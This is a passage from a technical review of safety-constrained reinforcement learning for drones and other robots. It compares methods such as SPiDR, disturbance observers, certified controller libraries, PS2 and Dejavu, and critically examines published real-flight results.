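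These studies measure the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator, so a real robot's margin would also need to include the difference between the simulator and reality. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap directly with real data. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the function with a neural network, but also tests it only in simulators.

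### The gap on a real octorotor

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) measured the gap on a real eight-rotor drone weighing about 10 kg. Every half second, a policy trained in simulation adjusted the drone's velocity commands by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction to counteract wind. The team flew a short E-shaped course four times and a longer course once. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift at a constant height and measuring its speed. They then repeated the flights in simulation with the estimated wind plus turbulence.

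| Course | Mean deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Short, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Long, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Long, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

The real drone deviated more than twice as far as the simulated one (the short-course figures are averages over several flights). Coursey and colleagues consider the transfer good enough for some uses because the drone never left a corridor extending 5 m to each side of its path, but on the long course it came within about 1 cm of the edge. Five flights are too few to set a reliable limit. Even if they were independent and comparable, the largest deviation would have only a 23% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile.

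To find the cause, the team compared the distribution of each measurement in simulated and real flights. The largest difference was in yaw, the direction the drone faces. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the real drone's autopilot was in a flight mode that turned it towards its next waypoint. The team also trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct measurements from simulated flights. On real data, its reconstruction errors were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. Without the yaw measurements, the errors were much smaller.

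The flight mode explains the difference in yaw but may not explain the larger deviations. The drone did not stray much farther when it flew south, and the team did not repeat the flights with a fixed yaw. The real autopilot's control loops also differed from the simulated ones. Even so, comparing individual measurements exposed a mismatch that a wider safety margin would only have hidden.

### Will future flights resemble the sampled ones?

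A new policy can fly through states that the sampled flights rarely reached. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the mismatch from random states and commands. For the real drone, they fitted the safety filter's model to flights by policies trained without the filter, then also used the filter with other policies. Changing the policy matters less if its flights overlap with the sampled ones. Suppose a bound on the mismatch has a 0.5% chance of failing at each step of the sampled flights. If the new policy visits no combination of state and command more than ten times as often as those flights did, the chance is at most 5% per step. This limit does not apply to combinations that never occurred in the samples.

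One solution is to use simulation-gap functions, which cover every state in a chosen region, whichever policy flies the drone. This works only if the gap changes gradually between the grid points. Another solution is to measure the gap again with the final policy and filter, and again whenever either changes.

Errors can also compound over a plan, as they can in behaviour cloning. If a predictive filter plans ten steps ahead and each one-step error is at most w, the total error can reach 12.6w if errors grow by 5% per step, but only 4.5w if feedback shrinks them by 20% per step. The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used relies on feedback to bring nearby paths closer together. Because each new plan starts from the drone's measured state, prediction errors from earlier plans don't carry over.

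The gap can change with conditions even if the policy stays the same. Akella and colleagues' study of walking gaits found different gaps for the same four-legged robot in different environments. One way to allow for this is to treat each environment as a sample. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how large the gap is across a population of scenarios, even if some have more real data than others. The result still depends on future scenarios coming from the same population, so tests on calm days do not provide a bound for windy ones.

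The bound can instead adapt during the flight. Akella, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control*, using a 2.5 kg drone subjected to wind, ground effect and a pulling tether. The software records how far each movement differs from a simple model's prediction, takes the largest error from each short stretch of flight, adds an allowance for nearby positions, and fits a bound that varies with position. The drone flew better after less than a minute of data. However, the software can only learn from disturbances that have already affected the drone, so the first strong gust may still exceed the bound.

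A learned bound can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a drone that used a learned disturbance bound switched to its backup controller less often than one that used an assumed worst case. This is an improvement only if the learned bound still covers the real disturbances.

*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) tests adaptive bounds on a simulated planar quadrotor, including in a case meant to represent changing noise. In that case, the simulator randomly chooses between two types of noise at each step. If the odds of each type stay the same, the noise follows one fixed distribution, so this is not a strong test of changing conditions. A better test would use one type for the first half of the flight and the other for the second.

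More realistic simulated wind may not help much. In simulation, *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) found that the structure of the turbulence used in training had little effect on robustness. It recommends measuring the motors, propellers, sensors and delays instead. For powerful racing-type drones, it suggests starting with hover under motion capture, then adding gusts from fans before flying outdoors. At each stage, engineers can compare the errors with the existing bound and increase the margin before moving on.

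## Which training methods preserve safety constraints on hardware?

A team that knows its simulator is inaccurate can add a margin to the safety filter or train the policy to allow for the error. The usual training method is domain randomisation. On two real robots, a small race car and a four-legged walker, policies trained this way broke safety constraints that they had satisfied in simulation. Policies trained with SPiDR, a modified version of the method, satisfied the same constraints on both robots. Other methods offer stricter guarantees, but much of the evidence for them comes from simulation.

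### Why an average over simulators can hide a violation

With a safety constraint, domain randomisation maximises the average reward across simulators while keeping the average cost within a budget. Randomising only the sensitive, uncertain parameters can help a drone track a path. However, the average cost is a poor guide to safety. Each simulator represents a drone that the policy might have to fly, and the cost on the real drone can exceed the budget even when the average does not.

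For example, suppose a drone flies at a wall at 2 m/s and the policy chooses when to brake. Ten simulators have braking accelerations from 2.1 to 3.0 m/s² in steps of 0.1, so the drone needs between 0.67 and 0.95 m to stop. Each flight that crosses the wall has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average cost of 0.1. Braking late saves time, so training might produce a policy that brakes 0.92 m from the wall. The drone then crosses the wall only in the simulator with the weakest braking, and the average cost meets the budget. If the real drone also brakes at 2.1 m/s², it crosses the wall on every flight and its average cost is 1, ten times the budget.

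One solution is to require the policy to meet the budget in each simulator separately. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a finite set of sampled models and includes tests on real robots. In the wall example, the policy would have to start braking at least 0.95 m from the wall.

Even that fails if all the simulators share the same error. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove this with a task in which the agent makes a single choice. Either option may lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. With one choice of numbers, the results are:

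| | Chance in every simulator | Chance in reality | Real cost (budget 4.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 55% | 60% | 5.40 |
| Option 2 | 50% | 55% | 4.95 |

Option 1 earns more reward than option 2 and exactly meets the budget in every simulator, so training selects it. But the simulators are wrong by only five percentage points, and that is enough for option 1 to exceed the budget in reality, where option 2 would have been safe.

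Making the simulators more varied does not always prevent constraint violations. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still violated its constraint in a more realistic simulator.

Moving a policy to a new simulator can also reduce its safety much more than its performance. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, velocity tracking was similar in both simulators, but the mean maximum depth of intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 mm.

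### How SPiDR bounds the real cost

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It rests on an upper bound for the real cost of any policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

Here γ is the discount factor. D is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and commands that the policy encounters in simulation. When the next state is random, D compares the two probability distributions. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state.

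At each step, the mismatch puts the real drone in a slightly different state from the simulated one, which changes its expected future cost by at most L times the distance between the two states. Adding up these changes over a discounted flight multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, L = 0.5 per metre and an average mismatch of 1 mm, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to about 0.05. A policy with a budget of 0.1 would therefore have to keep its simulated cost below 0.05.

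Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead. From the same state and command, n simulators with different parameters each predict the next state. SPiDR calculates the variance of each state variable across these predictions and adds the variances together to get v. Training then replaces the cost c with

c + λv

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The full procedure is:

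1. Create many simulators with random parameters, and give each one its own group of n others for comparison.
2. Fly the policy in each main simulator. At every step, have the comparison group predict the next state too.
3. Calculate v from the group's predictions and record c + λv as the cost.
4. Train the policy with any algorithm for constrained problems.

The method differs from ordinary domain randomisation only in the cost it records. In three simulated tasks, groups of at least eight kept the policy within budget, and groups of up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

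In the wall example, the ten simulators differ in how much speed the drone loses while braking. If a step lasts 40 ms, the loss per step ranges from 8.4 to 12 cm/s, which gives a variance of about 0.00013. Braking takes about 20 steps, so with λ = 20 the penalty adds up to about 0.05. That leaves only 0.05 of the budget for crossing the wall, and a failure in one simulator adds 0.1, so the policy has to stop in time in all ten. With λ = 50, the penalty alone would exceed the budget, so the policy would also have to approach more slowly or brake more gently.

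### What SPiDR's theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real system. The proof requires that the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term in the worst case and that some policy can meet the budget. It also requires L to be finite, so that a small change in the state never causes a sudden jump in expected cost. Collisions can break this last condition. In the wall example, moving a millimetre can change a flight's cost from 0 to 1, so L is finite only if noise smooths out the jump.

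A second theorem gives conditions under which disagreement can be used in place of mismatch. The real dynamics and every simulator must be close to the average of the simulators, the state space must be bounded, and the predictions must always differ by some minimum amount. A large enough λ then makes the penalty sufficient with high probability. The theorem's measure of closeness requires random noise in the dynamics, and it can be infinite if the simulators are deterministic and their parameters vary continuously.

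These conditions rule out the most worrying case, in which all the simulators make the same error. If none of them includes a delay, for example, the delay causes no disagreement between them and adds nothing to the penalty. SPiDR may still help by making the policy more cautious in general. In one test, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car without tyre forces or detailed motor dynamics, then added both for the evaluation. Of the four methods they compared, only SPiDR met the constraint.

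### SPiDR on real robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two robots, a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles, and motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The quadruped had to follow velocity commands. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

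| | Race car | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary randomisation, in simulation | Within budget | Within budget |
| Ordinary randomisation, on the robot | Over budget | Over budget |
| SPiDR, on the robot | Within budget | Within budget |

The SPiDR policies were not noticeably worse at their tasks. On the race car they did better, because the policies trained with ordinary randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. The quadruped completed every trial without falling.

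Neither robot is a drone, and both can brake without tilting first. Rare failures are also easy to miss with so few trials, because a failure that happens in one run out of 20 has a 77% chance of not appearing in five.

The choice of λ also depended partly on the real robots. As and colleagues recommend choosing a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost. They suggest trying the largest value first on the robot, then lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the first run is safe and the later ones only improve performance. But a team has to judge what is large enough before it has any real data.

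A simpler approach is to train with a smaller budget. When As and colleagues tried this on the race car with budgets of 7.5 and 0, the real cost fell but stayed over the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm did not find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget penalises every state equally, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators' predictions differ most. On a simulated cart-pole, they differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors grow fastest.

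Some evidence from a real drone supports another constrained training method. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Crazyflie flew between waypoints without collisions, using a policy trained only in simulation. The method guarantees that the constraint is satisfied with high probability throughout training, but because that training is simulated, the guarantee does not cover the simulation-to-reality gap.

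### Estimating the disturbance in flight

Kalaria and colleagues tested a safety filter on a small racing car. The filter relies on a *disturbance observer*, which compares the measured motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to a disturbance, such as wind or a weak motor. The filter's margin then has to cover only the error in the estimated disturbance.

Suppose a disturbance lowers dh/dt by d, and the observer updates its estimate d̂ according to

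rate of change of d̂ = k(d − d̂)

If d changes by at most r per second, the error eventually falls to r/k or less. In the earlier example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s required a worst-case margin of 10 cm. If that disturbance changes by at most 0.1 m/s each second, an observer with k = 5 per second reduces the error to 0.02 m/s and the margin to 2 cm.

A sudden gust breaks the assumption about r. If the same disturbance appears all at once when the drone is at its limit and the filter has no extra margin, the drone overshoots the limit by about 1.3 cm before the estimate catches up, compared with up to 10 cm without an observer. A larger k would shorten the lag but make the estimate more sensitive to sensor noise and delay.

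This approach needs no randomised training and adds little computation to the filter. But it requires a bound on how fast the disturbance can change, and a drone with enough thrust to counteract it. Akella and colleagues have flown a related method on a real drone.

### Choosing only from certified controllers

Another method limits the policy to choices already known to be safe. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built a library of 81 conventional controllers for a quadrotor that has to reach a point and hover. Every tenth of a second, the policy selects one to fly the drone.

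Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Tsai and colleagues therefore use a single function V, called a *common Lyapunov function*, for the whole library of controllers. V measures the size of the drone's errors in position, velocity and other variables. If every controller prevents V from rising once it reaches a limit ρ, V can never exceed ρ, whatever order the policy uses the controllers in. This holds even for an untrained policy that selects controllers at random.

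The proof requires an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. "Safe" means only that the tracking errors stay within bounds, so the certificate does not cover obstacle avoidance unless the designer relates those bounds to the obstacles.

Tsai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Under ideal conditions, the policy held its position with an average error of 10.9 mm, compared with 13.3 mm for one fixed controller from the same library. They then tested what happens when the proof's conditions fail by adding delay and other errors. In these tests, they counted a flight as safe if the drone stayed above 15 cm, stayed within 6 m sideways, and tilted no more than about 60 degrees.

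| Sensing delay | Fixed controller | Policy with certified library | Policy with uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% safe | 100% safe | 100% safe |
| 60 ms | 100% safe | 100% safe | 2% safe |
| 60 ms, with wind, noise and a wrong model | 100% safe | 100% safe | 0% safe |

With a delay of 100 ms, none of the policies stayed safe.

The difference at 60 ms may not be due to the certificate. The uncertified library contained a wider range of controllers, including more aggressive ones, which usually tolerate less delay. A fairer comparison would use libraries with equally aggressive controllers. The fixed controller was as safe as the certified policy, so the main benefit of learning here was more accurate hovering.

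### PS2 and its learned backup policy

PS2, described in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), gives the policy more freedom and checks at every step that the drone can still reach safety. Yun, Li and Azizan start with a small terminal set where a simple controller keeps the system safe, like that of a predictive safety filter. They then train the rest in two phases.

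In the first phase, a backup policy learns to reach this set as quickly as possible without violating the constraint. In the second, another policy learns the task. A filter simulates the backup policy from the drone's current state for a fixed time and calculates how each possible command would change that simulated flight. Among the commands that keep the backup flight safe, it selects the one closest to the task policy's choice.

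The backup policy doesn't need its own safety proof, because the filter checks where the policy would take the drone. The filter treats any state the policy can't recover from as unsafe, so a poor backup policy makes the drone too cautious but not unsafe. As long as the drone starts in a state from which the backup works, the filter can always find a safe command within the motors' limits, because the backup's own command meets the conditions.

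All of this assumes that the model is exact and that the filter runs fast enough to prevent violations between its checks.

Yun and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, keeping a wheeled vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a vertical loop. They report 100% safety and better performance than every other method they tested. Their quadrotor model has ten state variables. A full model has twelve, so theirs probably leaves out the rotation rates and assumes the drone can change them instantly. The paper's listed contributions don't include a hardware flight.

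### Adapting the policy on the real system

Real flights reveal the gap between simulation and reality, so a team may want to keep improving its policy after the first deployment. But each new policy could be unsafe the first time it flies. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) proposes a test for this called Dejavu, which estimates the real-world cost of a new, simulator-trained policy from flights by an older policy already known to be safe.

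For example, suppose the safe policy passes a pillar on the left in 80% of flights, at an average cost of 0.10, and on the right in 20%, at an average cost of 0.02. The new policy would go left in 40% of flights and right in 60%. Dejavu gives each recorded left-hand flight a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each right-hand flight a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.052

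which is the new policy's expected cost, even though it has never flown. The simulator plays no part in this calculation, so a poor simulator cannot make an unsafe policy more likely to pass. It only produces more policies that fail or that need more data.

Dejavu then calculates an upper confidence bound on the cost and deploys the new policy if the bound is within the budget. The bound stays valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes. With an ordinary confidence bound, repeated checks would make a false pass more likely.

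Each test can still be wrong, and over many updates these risks would add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu also adds a successful test's share to the next test's, so that later tests don't become too strict. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was therefore at most 10%, however many updates followed.

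"Unsafe" here means the expected cost exceeds the budget, so a policy that passes may still hit an obstacle occasionally. The guarantee assumes that the flights are independent and that conditions never change.

The main practical problem is the amount of real data needed. The weights multiply at every step, so if the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each recorded command, the weight reaches about 145 after 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 commands a second. Dejavu needs a known limit on the weights, so each new policy must stay close to the old one. If the weighted cost of a flight can range from 0 to 10, the budget is 0.1, and the new policy's true cost is 0.05, then by Tangri and Calliess's formula a test with a 2% chance of error needs at least 1,550 flights on average.

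Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, each with a second, deliberately over-optimistic simulator for training. Dejavu stayed within its safety guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe. SPiDR needed a separately tuned penalty for each task but used no data from the target environment, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of such data on each of the two robot tasks. A drone that receives 50 commands a second would have to fly for about 56 hours to collect that much.

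Dejavu learns only from flights by the safe policy, but other methods let the new policy explore. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator, and learns a model of the real system. The robot tries promising new behaviour and returns to the cautious policy when the model predicts too much risk. The paper proves that the robot stays safe throughout learning and that the total reward it loses while learning is limited. It also tests the method on real hardware. The proof assumes the cautious policy is safe in reality, which a team would have to establish first.

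The number of real trials needed also depends on how good the final policy must be. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains on many related tasks, then adapts safely to a new one. The number of samples grows with 1/ε², where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, so halving ε requires four times as many samples. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest tasks. The experiments use a gridworld.

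### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the team must know | Cost in performance | Extra computing | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | A range for each parameter | Less accurate tracking if the ranges are wide | More varied training | Real car and quadruped (over budget) |
| SPiDR | The ranges, and a large enough penalty | More cautious where simulators disagree | Slightly longer training | Real car and quadruped (within budget) |
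| Disturbance observer | How fast the disturbance can change | A small margin | Little, but at every control step | Real car |
| Certified library | An accurate model | Only the library's controllers are available | Very little in flight | Simulated quadrotor |
| PS2 | An accurate model | Depends on how well the backup recovers | A simulated backup flight at every step | Quadrotor model with ten variables |
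| Dejavu | A safe first policy | Each update must be small | Little, but many real flights | Simulated benchmarks |

Of these methods, SPiDR has the best hardware evidence for a first flight with no real data, but a team would have to choose the penalty without a drone result to guide it. The certified library and PS2 enforce limits at every moment instead of on average, which is better for avoiding collisions, but they need a margin for model error before their guarantees can apply to a real drone. Dejavu is more useful once a team has a safe policy that flies the same task every day.

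A team could combine some of these methods by training with SPiDR, adding an observer-based filter in flight, and using Dejavu to decide when to replace the policy. The filter would change how the drone responds to the policy's commands, so the training simulators would have to include it. Dejavu would also require every test flight to use the same filter and filter settings as the new policy will.

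## How well have safety-constrained drone controllers kept their limits in real flight?

SPiDR's policies stayed within their safety budget on a race car and a quadruped, but the evidence for quadrotors comes from other methods. Published flights with constrained controllers include few collisions, but most studies included 25 flights or fewer, and some do not report whether the drone stayed within its limits.

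### Training with the filter in the loop

A policy trained on its own can fly badly once a safety filter starts correcting its commands. In a study published in January 2025, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with a predictive safety filter already in place. Their training differed from the usual kind in these ways:

- The filter corrects each command before the simulated drone carries it out.
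- The policy loses reward in proportion to the square of each correction, so it learns to propose commands that need none.
- Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

The first tests used a simulated Crazyflie. The filter made each training step about five times slower, but policies trained with the filter and the safe starting states reached 80% of their final score ten times faster. In tests from 100 starting states, no policy violated a limit with the filter on, but every policy did with it off. One policy's average score also fell from 214 to 31 out of 250 when the filter was off, so it had come to depend on the filter.

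The team then made 25 flights with a real Crazyflie, five with each of five controllers. In each 15-second flight, the drone was meant to follow a figure-eight that extended beyond the position limit of 0.95 m, so no controller could follow it exactly without breaking the limit. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375. This was only slightly better than the 312 scored by a policy trained with a simple penalty for violations instead. A policy trained with neither scored 264.

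These scores measure how closely the drone followed the path, not whether it stayed within its limits. The study does not report how many violations occurred in the real flights. Its claim of zero violations during evaluation refers to the simulated tests, and the table of flight results lists only violations during training. Policies trained with the filter broke the limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% in the earlier simulation study. The increase probably came from the random physical parameters and noise that the team added to prepare the policies for real flight. At a rate of 2.7%, a 15-second flight would have about 10 steps outside the limits, but the finished policies may have done better because the training figures include their early mistakes.

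The missing count matters because the filter's guarantee did not cover all the errors the team had measured. The largest one-step mismatch on the real drone was 0.1267, but the filter allowed for only 0.0515. Each number combines errors in position, speed and tilt, so 0.0515 could mean an error of 5 cm, 5 cm/s or 3 degrees.

The largest mismatch in the simulation study was 0.0205, about a sixth of the largest in the real flights. This ratio does not measure the simulation-to-reality gap, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used different models in the two studies. The simulation model had twelve state variables and predicted 20 ms ahead, while the model for the real flights was linear, had six variables, and predicted 40 ms ahead.

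### Limiting the worst moment

The policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, from October 2026, flies without a safety filter. Its training limits a smooth approximation of the highest cost during a flight, instead of the total cost:

C = (1/κ) · log(average of e^(κcₜ))

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and κ is 20. If a 300-step flight has a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at the others, its average cost is 0.003, but C is 0.71.

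C was better at identifying flights with collisions than the total cost, which a standard CMDP limits. When the team compared a random flight that had a collision with a random one that did not, C was higher for the flight with the collision 99.8% of the time, while the total cost was higher 69.7% of the time.

In 10,240 simulated flights, the policy reached every goal but entered an obstacle in about 45 (0.44%). Its clearance was 1.8 cm or less in 5% of flights. An earlier method that penalises closeness to obstacles also reached every goal, with no collisions, and stayed at least 66 cm from obstacles in 95% of flights, but it scored worse on speed tracking and smoothness.

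A clearance of 18 mm is too small to cover even the average gap between the training simulator and Gazebo, the second simulator, where the mean deepest incursion rose to 18.8 mm. The paper does not report how many of the 100 Gazebo flights entered an obstacle, but the standard deviation of 21.7 mm implies that at least 43 did. Fewer incursions would have had to be deeper to produce the same mean, which would have made the standard deviation larger.

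The team repeated 10% of the Gazebo test cases on a real quadrotor and recorded no incursions. If each flight had a 43% chance of an incursion, the probability of ten flights without one would be only 0.4%. The real drone therefore either flew more safely than the simulated one or had easier cases.

The real drone's 8 cm incursion happened in a separate test, in which it flew a 12-leg course among four cylinders with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m. It flew all the legs in one continuous flight, so they were not independent tests.

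An incursion did not necessarily mean a real collision, because the policy avoided virtual cylinders whose positions it knew exactly, and the physical obstacles only roughly matched them. A collision could also go uncounted, because the paper measures clearance from the drone's centre of mass. If the propellers extend 15 cm from the centre, a drone with 10 cm of clearance counts as clear but would hit a real cylinder of the same size.

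### Hovering within a budget

A drone can meet a CMDP's budget and still violate its limits many times per flight. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Crazyflie to hover with its roll, pitch and yaw angles within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). One network proposes a command to maximise reward, and a second network learns to adjust it as little as possible while keeping the cost within budget. The cost is 1 for each angle outside its limit at each step, and the budget is 50. (The printed formula charges for angles *below* 0.2 radians, which must be a misprint, because it would penalise level flight.)

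In five rounds of real flight, this controller violated the angle limits an average of 47.8 times per round, compared with 242.2 for a standard policy trained without the constraint. The average was within the budget of 50 violations per round, but the standard deviation was 4.4, so some rounds probably exceeded the budget.

The constraint clearly reduced large tilts, but these results provide little evidence about collision avoidance, because a hovering drone can exceed an angle limit 48 times without harm, while a single violation of a distance limit could destroy it. The comparison also shows only that a policy trained to limit its angles does so better than one that was not. The team also tried a standard constrained method, but it failed to learn the task in simulation.

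### Obstacles on a slow path

In another 2024 study, Qi and colleagues flew a Crazyflie around a figure-eight with three small spheres on the path. A policy trained to follow the path proposed each command, and a CBF filter steered the drone around the spheres. They tested one policy trained with the filter and another that had the filter added after training. They flew both with and without a fan blowing at the drone, and describe all the flights as collision-free. They do not report how many flights they made or how close the drone came to the spheres.

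The simulated path takes 25 seconds to complete, with a top speed of about 0.36 m/s. If the real flights used the same path, a drone braking at 2.5 m/s² could stop in about 2.5 cm, and a 0.1-second delay would add only 3.6 cm. Errors that make fast flight dangerous have little effect at this speed.

The filter's limit may also have been too small to prevent contact. In the simulation, it keeps the drone's centre at least 15 cm from the centre of each sphere. The spheres have a radius of 10 cm, which leaves 5 cm for the drone, but its propeller tips are 6.3 cm from the drone's centre, according to the paper's dimensions.

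Qi and colleagues ran 20 simulated tests and report that their filters had zero collisions "when outliers are excluded". Excluding outliers is a more serious problem, because they are the failures a safety test is meant to find.

### Fast flight with a depth camera

The largest set of real flights comes from *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The drone detects obstacles with its own depth camera. The policy uses the depth image to choose a thrust and tilt 100 times a second, and a high-order CBF filter corrects the resulting acceleration to avoid the nearest visible obstacle point. The filter took about 0.09 ms per step and never more than 0.4 ms.

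The team flew the drone through four layouts of a 15 m indoor course, with 10 flights at each of three speeds in each layout. Four of the 120 flights failed, all in the two most cluttered layouts.

| Target speed | Success in simulation (160 flights) | Success in real flight (40 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 m/s | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 7 m/s | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| 9 m/s | 56.9% | Not flown |

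The drone succeeded more often in real flights than in simulation, but the simulated scenes were 64 m long and the real flights only 15 m. If the chance of failure per metre is constant, the simulated success rate of 73.8% over 64 m corresponds to 93% over 15 m, which is almost exactly the real result. The real flights therefore don't show that the simulator was pessimistic.

If each real flight covered the course once, the 120 flights totaled 1.8 km and about seven minutes in the air. At 7 m/s, the drone failed three times in 600 m. That failure rate would be far too high for a delivery drone, although most delivery routes are much less cluttered than this course.

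In a separate set of simulated tests at a high speed of 7 m/s, the filter raised the success rate from 52% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter as projecting commands onto a "provably safe set", yet a quarter of the flights with the filter still failed. Some of these drones may have got stuck instead of crashing, because a successful flight had to reach the goal. The proof assumes that the drone can see the relevant obstacle and accelerate as commanded. At 7 m/s, a drone that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop, and a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.7 m.

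Zhang and colleagues trained the policy only among stationary obstacles but also tested it with moving ones. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights and all 10 real ones. The real test was much easier because it had one obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, while the simulation had a dense group. Most of the simulated failures occurred when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view.

### Learning the disturbance in a canyon

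*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (August 2026) used real flights to test a safety check that learns how strong the disturbances are. A Crazyflie drone flew between two walls that gradually came closer together, and the air reflected off them disturbed it more and more. Its policy trained during the flight by imitating a conventional controller.

At each step, the software predicts a range for the coming disturbances, three standard deviations either side of their expected mean. It then calculates every state the drone could reach by following the policy's command. The drone follows the command if none of these states is inside a wall and it could return to its current state from every one of them. Otherwise, the conventional controller takes over for that step.

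Five flights used the learned range and five used a fixed worst-case range. In the narrow part of the canyon, 63% of commands passed with the learned range, compared with 25% with the worst-case range. The higher share gives the policy more data to learn from, but a range that is too narrow would also let more commands pass.

This can't be ruled out, because the paper doesn't report how often the real disturbance left the predicted range or how close the drone came to the walls. It includes a plot of the disturbances but no count of wall contacts. The flights were also very slow. Inside the canyon, the target moved forward 5 cm at a time, at most once every 10 seconds.

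### Comparing the flights

Two smaller studies also report collision avoidance on a Crazyflie. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone avoided two obstacles moving towards it. Its training simulator randomly varied drag, thrust and delays.

In *SafeSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025) trained drones to land among obstacles. One real drone started 3 m from its landing pad with three obstacles in the way, and succeeded in four of five flights. In 30 simulated runs, the success rate was about 95%. At that rate, five flights would have a 23% chance of at least one failure, so the real result is not evidence of a gap. The paper does not explain the failed flight. It also gives the same mean landing error (2.25 cm) and time (17 seconds) for the simulated and real flights, which would be a surprising coincidence.

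The table compares the studies that give enough detail. It includes the fourth-order CBF filter described earlier, which corrected a conventional controller instead of a learned policy.

| Study | Limit | Real flights | Sensing | Violations in simulation | Violations in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Position, speed and tilt | 25 | Motion capture | None in tests with the filter on | Not reported |
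| *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* | Stay outside virtual cylinders | About 10, plus a 12-leg circuit | Motion capture and motion sensors | 0.44% of flights in the training simulator; up to 97 mm deep in Gazebo | None in the first set; 8 cm on one leg of the circuit |
| Qi and colleagues (hovering) | Angles within 0.2 radians, with a budget of 50 violations | 5 | Motion capture | Within budget | 47.8 per round |
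| Qi and colleagues (figure-eight) | 15 cm from the centre of each sphere | Not reported | Motion capture | None in 20 tests, excluding outliers | No collisions, but clearance not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Avoid obstacles | 120, plus 10 with a moving obstacle | Depth camera | 3% to 26% of flights failed at 3 to 7 m/s | 4 of the 120 flights failed |
| *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* | Stay clear of the canyon walls | 10 | Motion capture | No simulated flights | Not reported |
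| Tadevosyan and colleagues | Avoid obstacles while landing | 5 | Motion capture | About 5% of runs failed | 1 flight failed |
| *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* | Avoid nine cylinders | 3 | Motion capture | No collisions in 300 flights | None |

### What ten clean flights can show

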